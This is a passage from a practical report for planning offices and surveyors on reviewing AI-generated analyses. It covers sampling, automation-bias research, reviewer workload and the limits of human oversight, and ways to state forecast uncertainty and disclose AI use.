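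Random samples are also poor at finding rare, serious errors. Suppose one of the 5,000 comments is the flood authority's formal objection and the system has recorded it as support. A random sample of 149 has only a 3% chance of including it. The reviewer should also read every comment from an official body and some of those the system is most likely to misclassify, such as very long comments or those in other languages. A surveyor sampling valuations might add the largest ones and any that changed sharply since last year. The office should keep the results of these targeted checks separate from those of the random sample, because they will probably contain more errors and would make the whole batch look worse than it is.

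An office with limited hours also has to choose between checking more outputs once and checking fewer outputs twice. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and each reviewer recognises half of the errors. Checking 300 outputs once gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Having two reviewers check the same 150 outputs takes the same effort. If they miss errors independently, together they would recognise 75% of the errors in those outputs, but their chance of finding at least one is only 90%. Single checks are therefore better for learning whether a system makes mistakes. The school forecast is only one output, so the extra hours should go to a second reviewer.

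### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person accepts something false, such as an invented reference. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem that the machine missed, such as the blank headcounts that disappeared from the jobs total in Section 5.

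Researchers were studying automation bias well before chatbots, and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of the evidence in a medical informatics journal in 2012. The best-known experiment with language models is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On one task, chosen because it lay beyond what the AI could do well, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. AI users who had been trained in writing prompts also did worse than the consultants without AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists such training among the safeguards that earlier experiments tried. The experiment used GPT-4, so it isn't a guide to how often today's systems fail, but it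 is better evidence of what capable professionals do when a system fails without warning.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a planner's work. Marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI-generated analyses of marketing data, with a plain-language explanation of what the code did. Although they were repeatedly warned that the AI often makes mistakes and were asked to find them, they frequently missed flaws serious enough to affect a business decision. Many of those flaws required no technical knowledge to recognise. A head of transport who reads an agent's summary of its own traffic model is in much the same position, but usually without the warnings.

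Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people abandon a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In one, *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The key question was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched their answer to this question to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so the advice led to a new mistake in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Because there were so few switches, the researchers relied on descriptive statistics, and the comparison by time pressure is only suggestive.

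*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to follow incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups differ in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

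These low percentages don't mean that reviewers catch over 90% of errors. The AI may have been right in many of the 560 pathology assessments. If it had been wrong in only 100 of them, its bad advice would have overturned a correct judgement in 38% of those cases. Both experiments also gave people a single answer to compare with their own, but a planner reviewing a forty-page report has to find an error before she can disagree with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that it tested only errors of commission, but many of the worst faults in AI-generated analysis are omissions.

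Some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all had experts doing work that matched their jobs, and when other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, they found much less of it. Experiments on the general public may therefore exaggerate how often an experienced modeller would accept a bad traffic forecast. But Virk and Liu's participants show that professional experience isn't always enough, particularly when subject experts have to spot an error in the analysis.

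*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999) provides a measured value for *d*. Raymond Panko had students look for errors that he had planted in a spreadsheet. Individuals found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. If the three members had missed errors independently, the groups would have found about 95%, so some errors were hard for everyone. Professionals might do better than students, and AI-generated errors might be harder to find than Panko's. Until an office has its own figure, it seems reasonable to plan samples on the assumption that a reviewer will find half of the errors.

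### More output than people can review

Even a good reviewer can't catch errors in an analysis she never sees. Programmers had this problem before planners did, because AI systems made code faster to write but not much faster to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company with a mandate to double output. The share of proposed code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

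The people who did review AI-written changes don't seem to have rushed. These changes were larger than others, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41. They attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up mainly by letting changes skip human review, not by reviewing faster. That may be sensible if those changes were trivial. But a manager who looked only at the completed reviews would have seen careful work and missed the growing share of changes that nobody had read. A planning office should therefore track what share of its AI-generated analyses get a human check, as well as how good those checks are.

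Reviewers are also using AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of work had pushed teams towards AI review. AI can save reviewers a lot of reading, but it won't direct them to faults it fails to detect, so those who follow its suggestions should also check some sections they pick at random.

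Suppose a planning office has one assurer with 30 hours a week, and a proper check takes six hours. She can check five analyses a week. If agents increase the number to ten, giving each one three hours would mean spending as much time on a parking estimate as on a school forecast. She could instead spend six hours on each of the three riskiest analyses and divide the remaining 12 hours among the other seven. If more than five of the ten are high-risk, she won't have time to check them all properly, and the office will have to find another assurer or produce fewer analyses. The office could also limit how many analyses may wait for review at once, so that a backlog slows production before it leads to rushed checks.

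### Does human oversight give false comfort?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such policies can make matters worse. The evidence, he says, suggests that people cannot reliably provide this oversight. A policy that relies on it anyway creates a false sense of security, makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and lets the agency and its supplier shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

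Adding a reviewer can increase harm if it leads an office to rely more on an AI system. Suppose an office without reviewers uses the system for only 100 minor decisions a year. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, two errors get through. The office then appoints a reviewer who catches half of the errors, feels safer, and uses the system for 300 decisions. The system now makes six errors, and three get through. Review has halved the share of decisions that are wrong, but the number of wrong decisions has still risen. The harm increases further if the extra 200 decisions are more important.

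One could reply that Green is too pessimistic about professionals' ability. The weaker bias among experts on realistic tasks supports this, though Virk and Liu's results limit how far a planner can rely on it.

Another answer is that agencies should fix weak oversight, not give up on it. The OCC's framework takes this approach. Besides the information and authority to intervene (Section 3), a reviewer needs expertise and capacity, according to the National Law Review, and an approval that amounts to clicking a button may not count. Greenberg Traurig adds that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight if they leave too little time to intervene. These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements, such as giving a junior officer ten minutes to approve a housing forecast. But they cover the reviewer's abilities and circumstances, not how many errors she catches, so she could meet all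 of them and still miss half of the errors.

Defenders of oversight can also point to accountability. A surveyor who must sign a reliability decision has a strong reason to read the output, and the client knows whom to hold responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. However, a surveyor without enough time or access takes the blame for errors she had little chance of finding, which is close to what Green objects to.

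Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before relying on either. His proposal is compatible with most of the replies, and it is a better rule for planners than simply requiring a human in the loop. An office that can't measure how many errors its reviewers catch shouldn't move a use of AI into a lower risk tier just because a person approves the outputs.

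### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Explanations from the AI system are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws even with explanations. Explanations worked better in Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. A planner should therefore ask for explanations that point to something she can verify, such as the row counts at each step or the page that supports a claim. A long argument that a growth rate is reasonable may make the forecast more persuasive without making it easier to check.

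General warnings seem weak on their own, since Virk and Liu warned their participants repeatedly. A specific warning, such as that this agent often gets the year of a dataset wrong, gives the reviewer a particular error to check for. No one has shown in these experiments that specific warnings work better than general ones, but adding one takes almost no effort.

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer has more support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice on nutrition. Participants in these conditions relied on wrong advice less often than those who only received advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so busy staff may try to avoid them. Judging first reduces the problem but does not remove it entirely, since the pathologists and the West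 Point cadets all did so and some still switched to a wrong answer. The method suits a single figure that an expert can estimate, such as peak traffic at a junction. It is much harder to apply to a literature review, although an assurer could list the main studies she expects to see before opening the review.

Checklists have less direct evidence. Virk and Liu came close to testing one when they divided the AI's analysis into clear steps and showed alternatives for each decision. This helped, but participants often struggled to reason through the steps. A checklist is likely to work best when each item calls for an action with a definite result. Counting the rows before and after each join, for example, will expose missing data even if the reviewer suspects nothing, so checks of this kind are also the best defence against omissions. A question such as "Is the method appropriate?" is less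 useful because answering it requires the judgement that the checklist was supposed to support.

In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't change how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the consequences worse. Evidence about effort strengthens the case for protected time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong labels when a correction took extra work. Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI also made fewer corrections. An office can reduce the effort of correction by making an analysis as easy to reject as to approve. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a two-page form, reviewers have a reason to approve doubtful work.

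Planting errors, which Section 5 suggested for testing AI checkers, is the only remedy here that also measures *d*. The Government Analysis Function gives no figures on whether training with a sabotaged model helps people catch more errors. For a planning office, the measurement may be more useful than the training. The office could add 20 errors to copies of old analyses, mix the copies into the reviewer's normal work and count how many of the errors she reports. Staff should know about these tests, and someone must keep a list of the altered copies so that none reaches a committee.

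Suppose the reviewer finds nine of the 20 planted errors. The best estimate of *d* is 45%, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 2% error rate, the office would need about 220 random checks if *d* is 68% and about 650 if it is 23%. It should plan for about 650 until further tests narrow the range. It should also include planted errors that are hard to spot, because it will overestimate how much its reviewers catch if they are all obvious slips.

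## How should weak results be explained?

Checks often find a weakness that nobody can fix before the decision. A growth rate may be based on ten unusual years, or the assurer may run out of time after opening only half the sources. A council can still use the analysis sensibly if it knows which result is weak, why, how far the result could move, whether that would change the decision, and what would strengthen the result.

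### From a disclaimer to a specific weakness

In Section 4's invented example, an agent forecast that a town would be 1,734 primary school places short in 20 years. Suppose the council is now deciding whether to buy three sites, each big enough for a school of 630 pupils. The report might carry a note like this:

> We used AI to help prepare this report. AI systems can make mistakes, so readers should treat its contents with caution.

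A councillor can do nothing with this note. It casts as much doubt on the number of pupils in the town today, which the council can count, as on the forecast for 2046. An office could also print it on every report without reading any of them. A specific statement is longer but much more useful:

> The forecast shortage of 1,734 places is weak because it assumes that the number of households will grow by 1.2% a year, the average for the past ten years, when one unusually large estate was built. At the 20-year average of 0.8%, the shortage would be 573 places, and the town would need one new school instead of three. If each added household also brought 0.2 pupils instead of 0.3, the town would have 118 places to spare and would need no new school. Counting the pupils on three recent estates would take two weeks and show which pupil rate is more realistic. We advise the council to wait for that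 count before buying any site.

This statement doesn't mention AI, because the growth rate would be just as doubtful if a person had chosen it. The council should already know about the AI from a separate notice (Section 3), and the assumptions log records where the rate came from. A statement should mention AI when its use helps explain the weakness, for example if an AI system sorted residents' comments and a check found that it had recorded sarcastic ones as support.

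The analyst needs help to write the part about the decision. She can't tell whether a shortage of 573 places affects the decision unless she knows that the council is buying land for schools of 630 pupils. The Government Analysis Function recommends that the commissioner explain at the start, if possible, what different degrees of uncertainty would mean for the decision.

Sometimes nobody can estimate how much a result could change. If the only source for a cost figure has disappeared, the statement should include that fact and list the conclusions that depend on the figure. An invented range would look more helpful but hide the problem.

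### The surveyor's reliability decision

RICS makes part of this task a duty by requiring a written reliability decision (Section 3), and Pullinger and Rowlands list what the decision must contain. The table applies their list to an invented case in which a surveyor uses AI summaries of forty leases to advise a buyer. The main concern, which Sawhney, Storey and Bagust raise in an article for RICS, is that an AI summary can miss the effect of an unusual break clause, a term that lets a party end a lease early.

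| Required item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The forty files are complete and include all later amendments |
| Key concerns, including the underlying data | The summaries may omit break clauses; six leases are poor scans |
| Reason for each concern | The system missed one break clause in a check of ten leases; it misread dates in two of the scans |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | A surveyor could read the break clauses in all forty leases; the seller could supply better copies of the six |
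| Effect on overall reliability | Rents are reliable; break rights and some dates are not |
| Conclusion on use | The summaries can reasonably support the estimate of current rent, but not advice on when tenants may leave |
| Named surveyor | J. Patel, who is appropriately qualified and accepts responsibility for the use of the output |

The named surveyor can write the decision or supervise whoever writes it. Either way, a client who later disputes the advice knows who accepted the summaries.

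The list requires the surveyor to say which result is weak and why, but not how much the advice could change or whether the client would decide differently. A surveyor could comply by writing "moderate effect on reliability" without telling the buyer that two break clauses could remove a third of the rent. The surveyor must also record whether anything could reduce a concern, but this item does not require anyone to take that step.

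If the surveyor concludes that an output cannot reasonably be used for its intended purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing and include the reasoning or a summary of it. Read literally, this applies even if the surveyor discards the summaries and reads all forty leases herself. The standard does not require the firm to send the client a favourable decision, so a buyer may never see concerns that the surveyor judged tolerable.

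A client can get those concerns by asking. On request, the firm must be able to supply written information about:

- the type of AI system, how it basically works and its limitations
- the checks the firm made before using the system
- how the firm identifies and manages the risks
- its decisions about the reliability of the output

The standard sets no deadline for a reply. It also doesn't require the firm to explain why the system produced a particular answer, which would often be impossible for a black box. A client asking about one valuation among thousands may find that no individual reliability decision exists, because firms can use dip samples for bulk work (Section 7). Clients who want to see one should therefore ask for it in the contract.

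### The assurance statement

The AQuA Book's equivalent describes the checking more than the output. An assurance statement is a brief description of the assurance that an analysis has had, and it should refer to known limitations and conditions. When analysts have had too little time for adequate checks, the Government Analysis Function wants them to acknowledge this explicitly in the statement. For the school forecast, a hurried team might write:

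> We reran the code on a fresh machine and matched the household data to the published figures. We opened 12 of the 30 cited sources and did not backtest the method. The predicted shortage depends heavily on the growth rate and the number of pupils per household. The council can use this forecast to choose sites to investigate, but it should not buy land based on it until we have finished the checks.

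The separate line for unfinished checks matters because the team doesn't yet know whether the unopened sources contain a problem. All 18 might support the report, or one might be made up. A reader who sees only "some limitations apply" can't tell whether the team found a fault or never looked for one.

Under the AQuA Book, the commissioner should understand the limits of the analysis and apply them. The line on use states those limits, so a council that buys land anyway can't blame the analyst for staying silent. The book also recommends checking the communication itself. AI-written summaries are worth checking because a language model asked to shorten a report to one page may keep the 1,734 and drop the sentence about growth.

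A surveyor could attach an assurance statement to a reliability decision, so that the client can see how much checking supports the judgement.

### Ranges, scenarios and fixed words

The right way to express uncertainty depends on where it comes from. If the method has a record of past errors for a quantity (Section 6), the report can give a range and should state how often outcomes are expected to fall inside it. The school forecast runs from 118 spare places to a shortage of 1,734 depending on the assumptions used, but nobody has estimated the chance that the true figure lies between them. If the report prints those two numbers as a plain range, readers may assume that the middle is most likely.

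Scenarios are useful for changes whose probability nobody can credibly estimate, such as a lasting shift to home working. The UK Department for Transport's Transport Analysis Guidance, which sets out how to appraise transport schemes, includes seven common scenarios to test alongside the core forecast. One has higher economic growth and another has lower. The others cover a shift between regions, changes in travel behaviour, new technology and two routes to lower carbon emissions. Testing a bypass against all seven shows a council whether it is worth building in most of the futures or only if the economy grows quickly. A scheme that passes in six of the seven doesn't have an 86% chance of success, because the scenarios have no probabilities attached.

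A one-off event, such as a developer starting work by 2028, needs a probability. Words like "likely" mean different things to different readers, so some organisations fix their meanings. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for written analysis in US intelligence agencies, uses these bands:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
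| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids analysts to state the probability of an event in the same sentence as their level of confidence, which depends on the evidence behind the judgement. A planner following it would write, "The developer is likely to start by 2028. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one phone call."

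Probability words with fixed meanings still don't work quite like numbers. In a laboratory experiment, *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that when the likelihood was medium or high, people made different decisions after reading words than after reading numbers, even when they translated the words into the intended numbers. The paper also notes that forecasters tend to prefer words, because vague ones help them stay credible after a forecast fails. A report should therefore print the number beside the word, as in "likely (about 70%)". If an AI system drafted the sentence, the analyst has to check that somebody actually estimated the 70%.

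| Kind of weakness | Suitable form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method has a measured record of errors | Range with its expected coverage | "18,000 to 22,000 vehicles a day, a range meant to hold 80% of outcomes" |
| The result depends on changes with no credible probability | Scenarios | Traffic with and without more home working |
| A single event may or may not happen | Percentage with a fixed word | "Likely (about 70%) to start by 2028" |
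| Evidence is missing or unchecked | Plain statement of the gap and what depends on it | "We could not find the source for the building cost" |

### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Analysts often fear that disclosing uncertainty will put their audience off. In *Somewhere Around That Number* (2019), an interview study of spreadsheet users, one participant, who presented financial forecasts to a bank, said of uncertainty that "people just don't like that". Another, who presented climate predictions to policymakers, thought that including it was the only honest option.

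van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

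| Average trust, on a seven-point scale | In the number | In the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust when readers saw a range could be due to chance, but the full-point drop when they saw the vague statement could not. Trust in the writers also fell, but this result was less robust and did not recur in the second experiment.

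These texts described the present, whereas planners mostly describe the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, ranges also had little effect when the figures were projections of future deaths. Statements that acknowledged uncertainty without quantifying it could reduce trust in both the number and the source.

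Kerr and colleagues cite a less favourable experiment, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single figure. Averages can also hide a minority who distrust ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports a re-analysis in which 25–49% of participants, depending on the study, saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Still, the review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) concludes that most research finds no loss of trust from ranges.

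The general AI disclaimer resembles the vague statement in these experiments because it raises a doubt without giving its size. The experiments did not test such a disclaimer, and the participants were members of the public reading a few sentences, not councillors reading a forty-page report. The resemblance is still a good reason to expect a specific disclaimer to reduce trust less than a general one.

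A range alone may not be enough, though. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width in their second experiment, readers did not see the number as significantly more or less certain. They probably had no way to judge whether 71,000 people either side was a lot. A council may have the same trouble with a range of 573 to 1,734 school places until the report explains that the lower figure means one school and the higher means three.

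### Does disclosing AI use lower trust?

Disclosing AI use seems to reduce trust more than giving a range does. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted supervisors, analysts, professors, investment funds and others less when they disclosed AI use. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use and 20% for graphic designers. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a clear "AI penalty" for messages that AI wrote and for those it only helped to write.

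*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment whose setting is closest to a planning office. Two junior analysts at a consulting firm wrote research briefs unaided, then revised each one with ChatGPT, and 92 managers at the firm rated the original and revised versions. When managers didn't know which versions had been revised with ChatGPT, they scored those versions 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. When they knew, the difference was 0.17 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop from 0.39 to 0.17 could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that disclosure lowered the scores.

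Telling managers about the AI had a clearer effect on how much credit they gave for effort. Managers who knew about it estimated that the AI-assisted version took roughly a quarter fewer hours than the unaided one. It had taken longer, because the analysts had written the unaided version first. Analysts who expect to lose credit this way have a reason to hide their use of AI. However, the briefs were sales pitches and the analysts used ChatGPT 3.5, so managers might react differently to a forecast from a current agent.

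Managers also suspected AI use when they were told nothing about it, in 78% of the AI-assisted briefs and 73% of the unaided ones. When told that the analysts had used no AI, they still suspected it 44% of the time. In research writing, disclosure may settle such doubts. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which readers speculated about who had written abstracts that carried no disclosure. Adding a disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust, but readers still gave abstracts written entirely by AI the lowest scores for quality and trust.

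The amount of detail may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. Trust fell only with the detailed version, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detail. Both kinds of disclosure led people to check sources more often. The result is tentative because the study had so few participants. Explaining how someone used AI also differs from explaining what is wrong with a result, and none of these experiments tested a specific statement of weakness like the one about school places.

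Lower trust isn't always a bad outcome. If an analysis contains an unchecked AI-generated forecast, it is sensible for a committee to trust it less and check more sources. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Deloitte's AI use in Australia was exposed in roughly this way (Section 2).

### Explanations that persuade without proof

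An analyst may hope to win back trust by explaining how the model works. A popular tool is the feature-importance chart, which ranks the model's inputs by how much they affect its output. The chart shows only how the model uses its inputs, so it can look sensible even when the model is wrong.

For example, suppose an AI model learns to predict car trips from past housing estates that all had one parking space per home. Three formulas fit these estates equally well:

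| Daily car trips | What the chart shows | Forecast for 200 homes with no parking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × homes | Only homes matter | 1,000 |
| 5 × parking spaces | Only parking matters | 0 |
| 2.5 × homes + 2.5 × parking spaces | Both matter equally | 500 |

Each chart would seem reasonable to a committee, but the data cannot show which formula is right. The choice of formula makes no difference until someone proposes a car-free estate, when the forecast could be anything from 0 to 1,000 trips. A committee would learn more from a sentence saying that the model's data included no estates without parking.

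A high ranking also does not show cause and effect (Section 6). Bus frequency may rank highly in a model of car ownership because bus companies run more services where fewer people own cars. These charts are still useful to analysts looking for faults. For example, if the site's reference number ranks as the most important input, something is wrong with the data.

An explanation written by a language model may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer (Section 4), and it can be persuasive whichever side it takes. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. Correct choices rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was instructed to promote a fund, so the experiment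 doesn't measure how often AI systems mislead people unprompted. But a councillor who finds an AI-written argument convincing has learned little about whether it is right.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting doubt. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to answer "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Raising the stakes did not significantly change this. A committee report could counter the effect by including "defer until we have better evidence" as a formal option.

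### Legal challenge and ignored advice

Some analysts leave out weaknesses because an objector might quote them in court or a client might dismiss the whole report. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, notes that experts hesitate to include uncertainty because it invites criticism and misunderstanding. This fear is reasonable, since a developer's lawyer would read out the sentence that calls the school forecast weak.

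But leaving the sentence out also carries a legal risk. In England, a court can quash a planning permission if an officer's report significantly misled the committee on a point that affected its decision, as the Court of Appeal explained in Mansell in 2017. A report that presents 1,734 places as a firm figure is easier to challenge on that ground than one that explains the growth rate. The weakness will probably be recorded anyway, in the assumptions log or the reliability decision. A client can ask a surveyor for the decision, and members of the public can request a council's records under freedom of information law.

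The known court cases about AI mostly concern unchecked work. Sawhney and colleagues cite a public database that had recorded more than 1,300 cases worldwide by early 2026, typically involving AI-generated material such as invented citations in court documents. In one case, a US contract appeals board struck out a party's entire brief. The database includes only such cases, so it can't show how often a candid caveat has harmed anyone.

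Admitting that a forecast is weak does not protect a council that then ignores the weakness. If the report advises waiting for a pupil count and the council buys all three sites the next day, the admission will help an objector. The council should either wait or record why it could not, for example because another buyer had made an offer. Deleting the admission would leave the forecast just as weak. A council facing a serious challenge needs a lawyer's advice on the wording, but the lawyer should not decide whether the weakness exists.

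Whether clients ignore sound work depends partly on how it is presented. If a report lists 25 caveats in the same small type, from rounding to the growth rate, a reader may skip them all or conclude that nothing in it is reliable. The analyst should put the one or two weaknesses that could change the decision beside the headline figure and move the rest to an appendix. She should also identify the results that hold up. In the school report, she could add that if local records confirm 0.3 pupils per added household, the town will need at least one new school at either growth rate.
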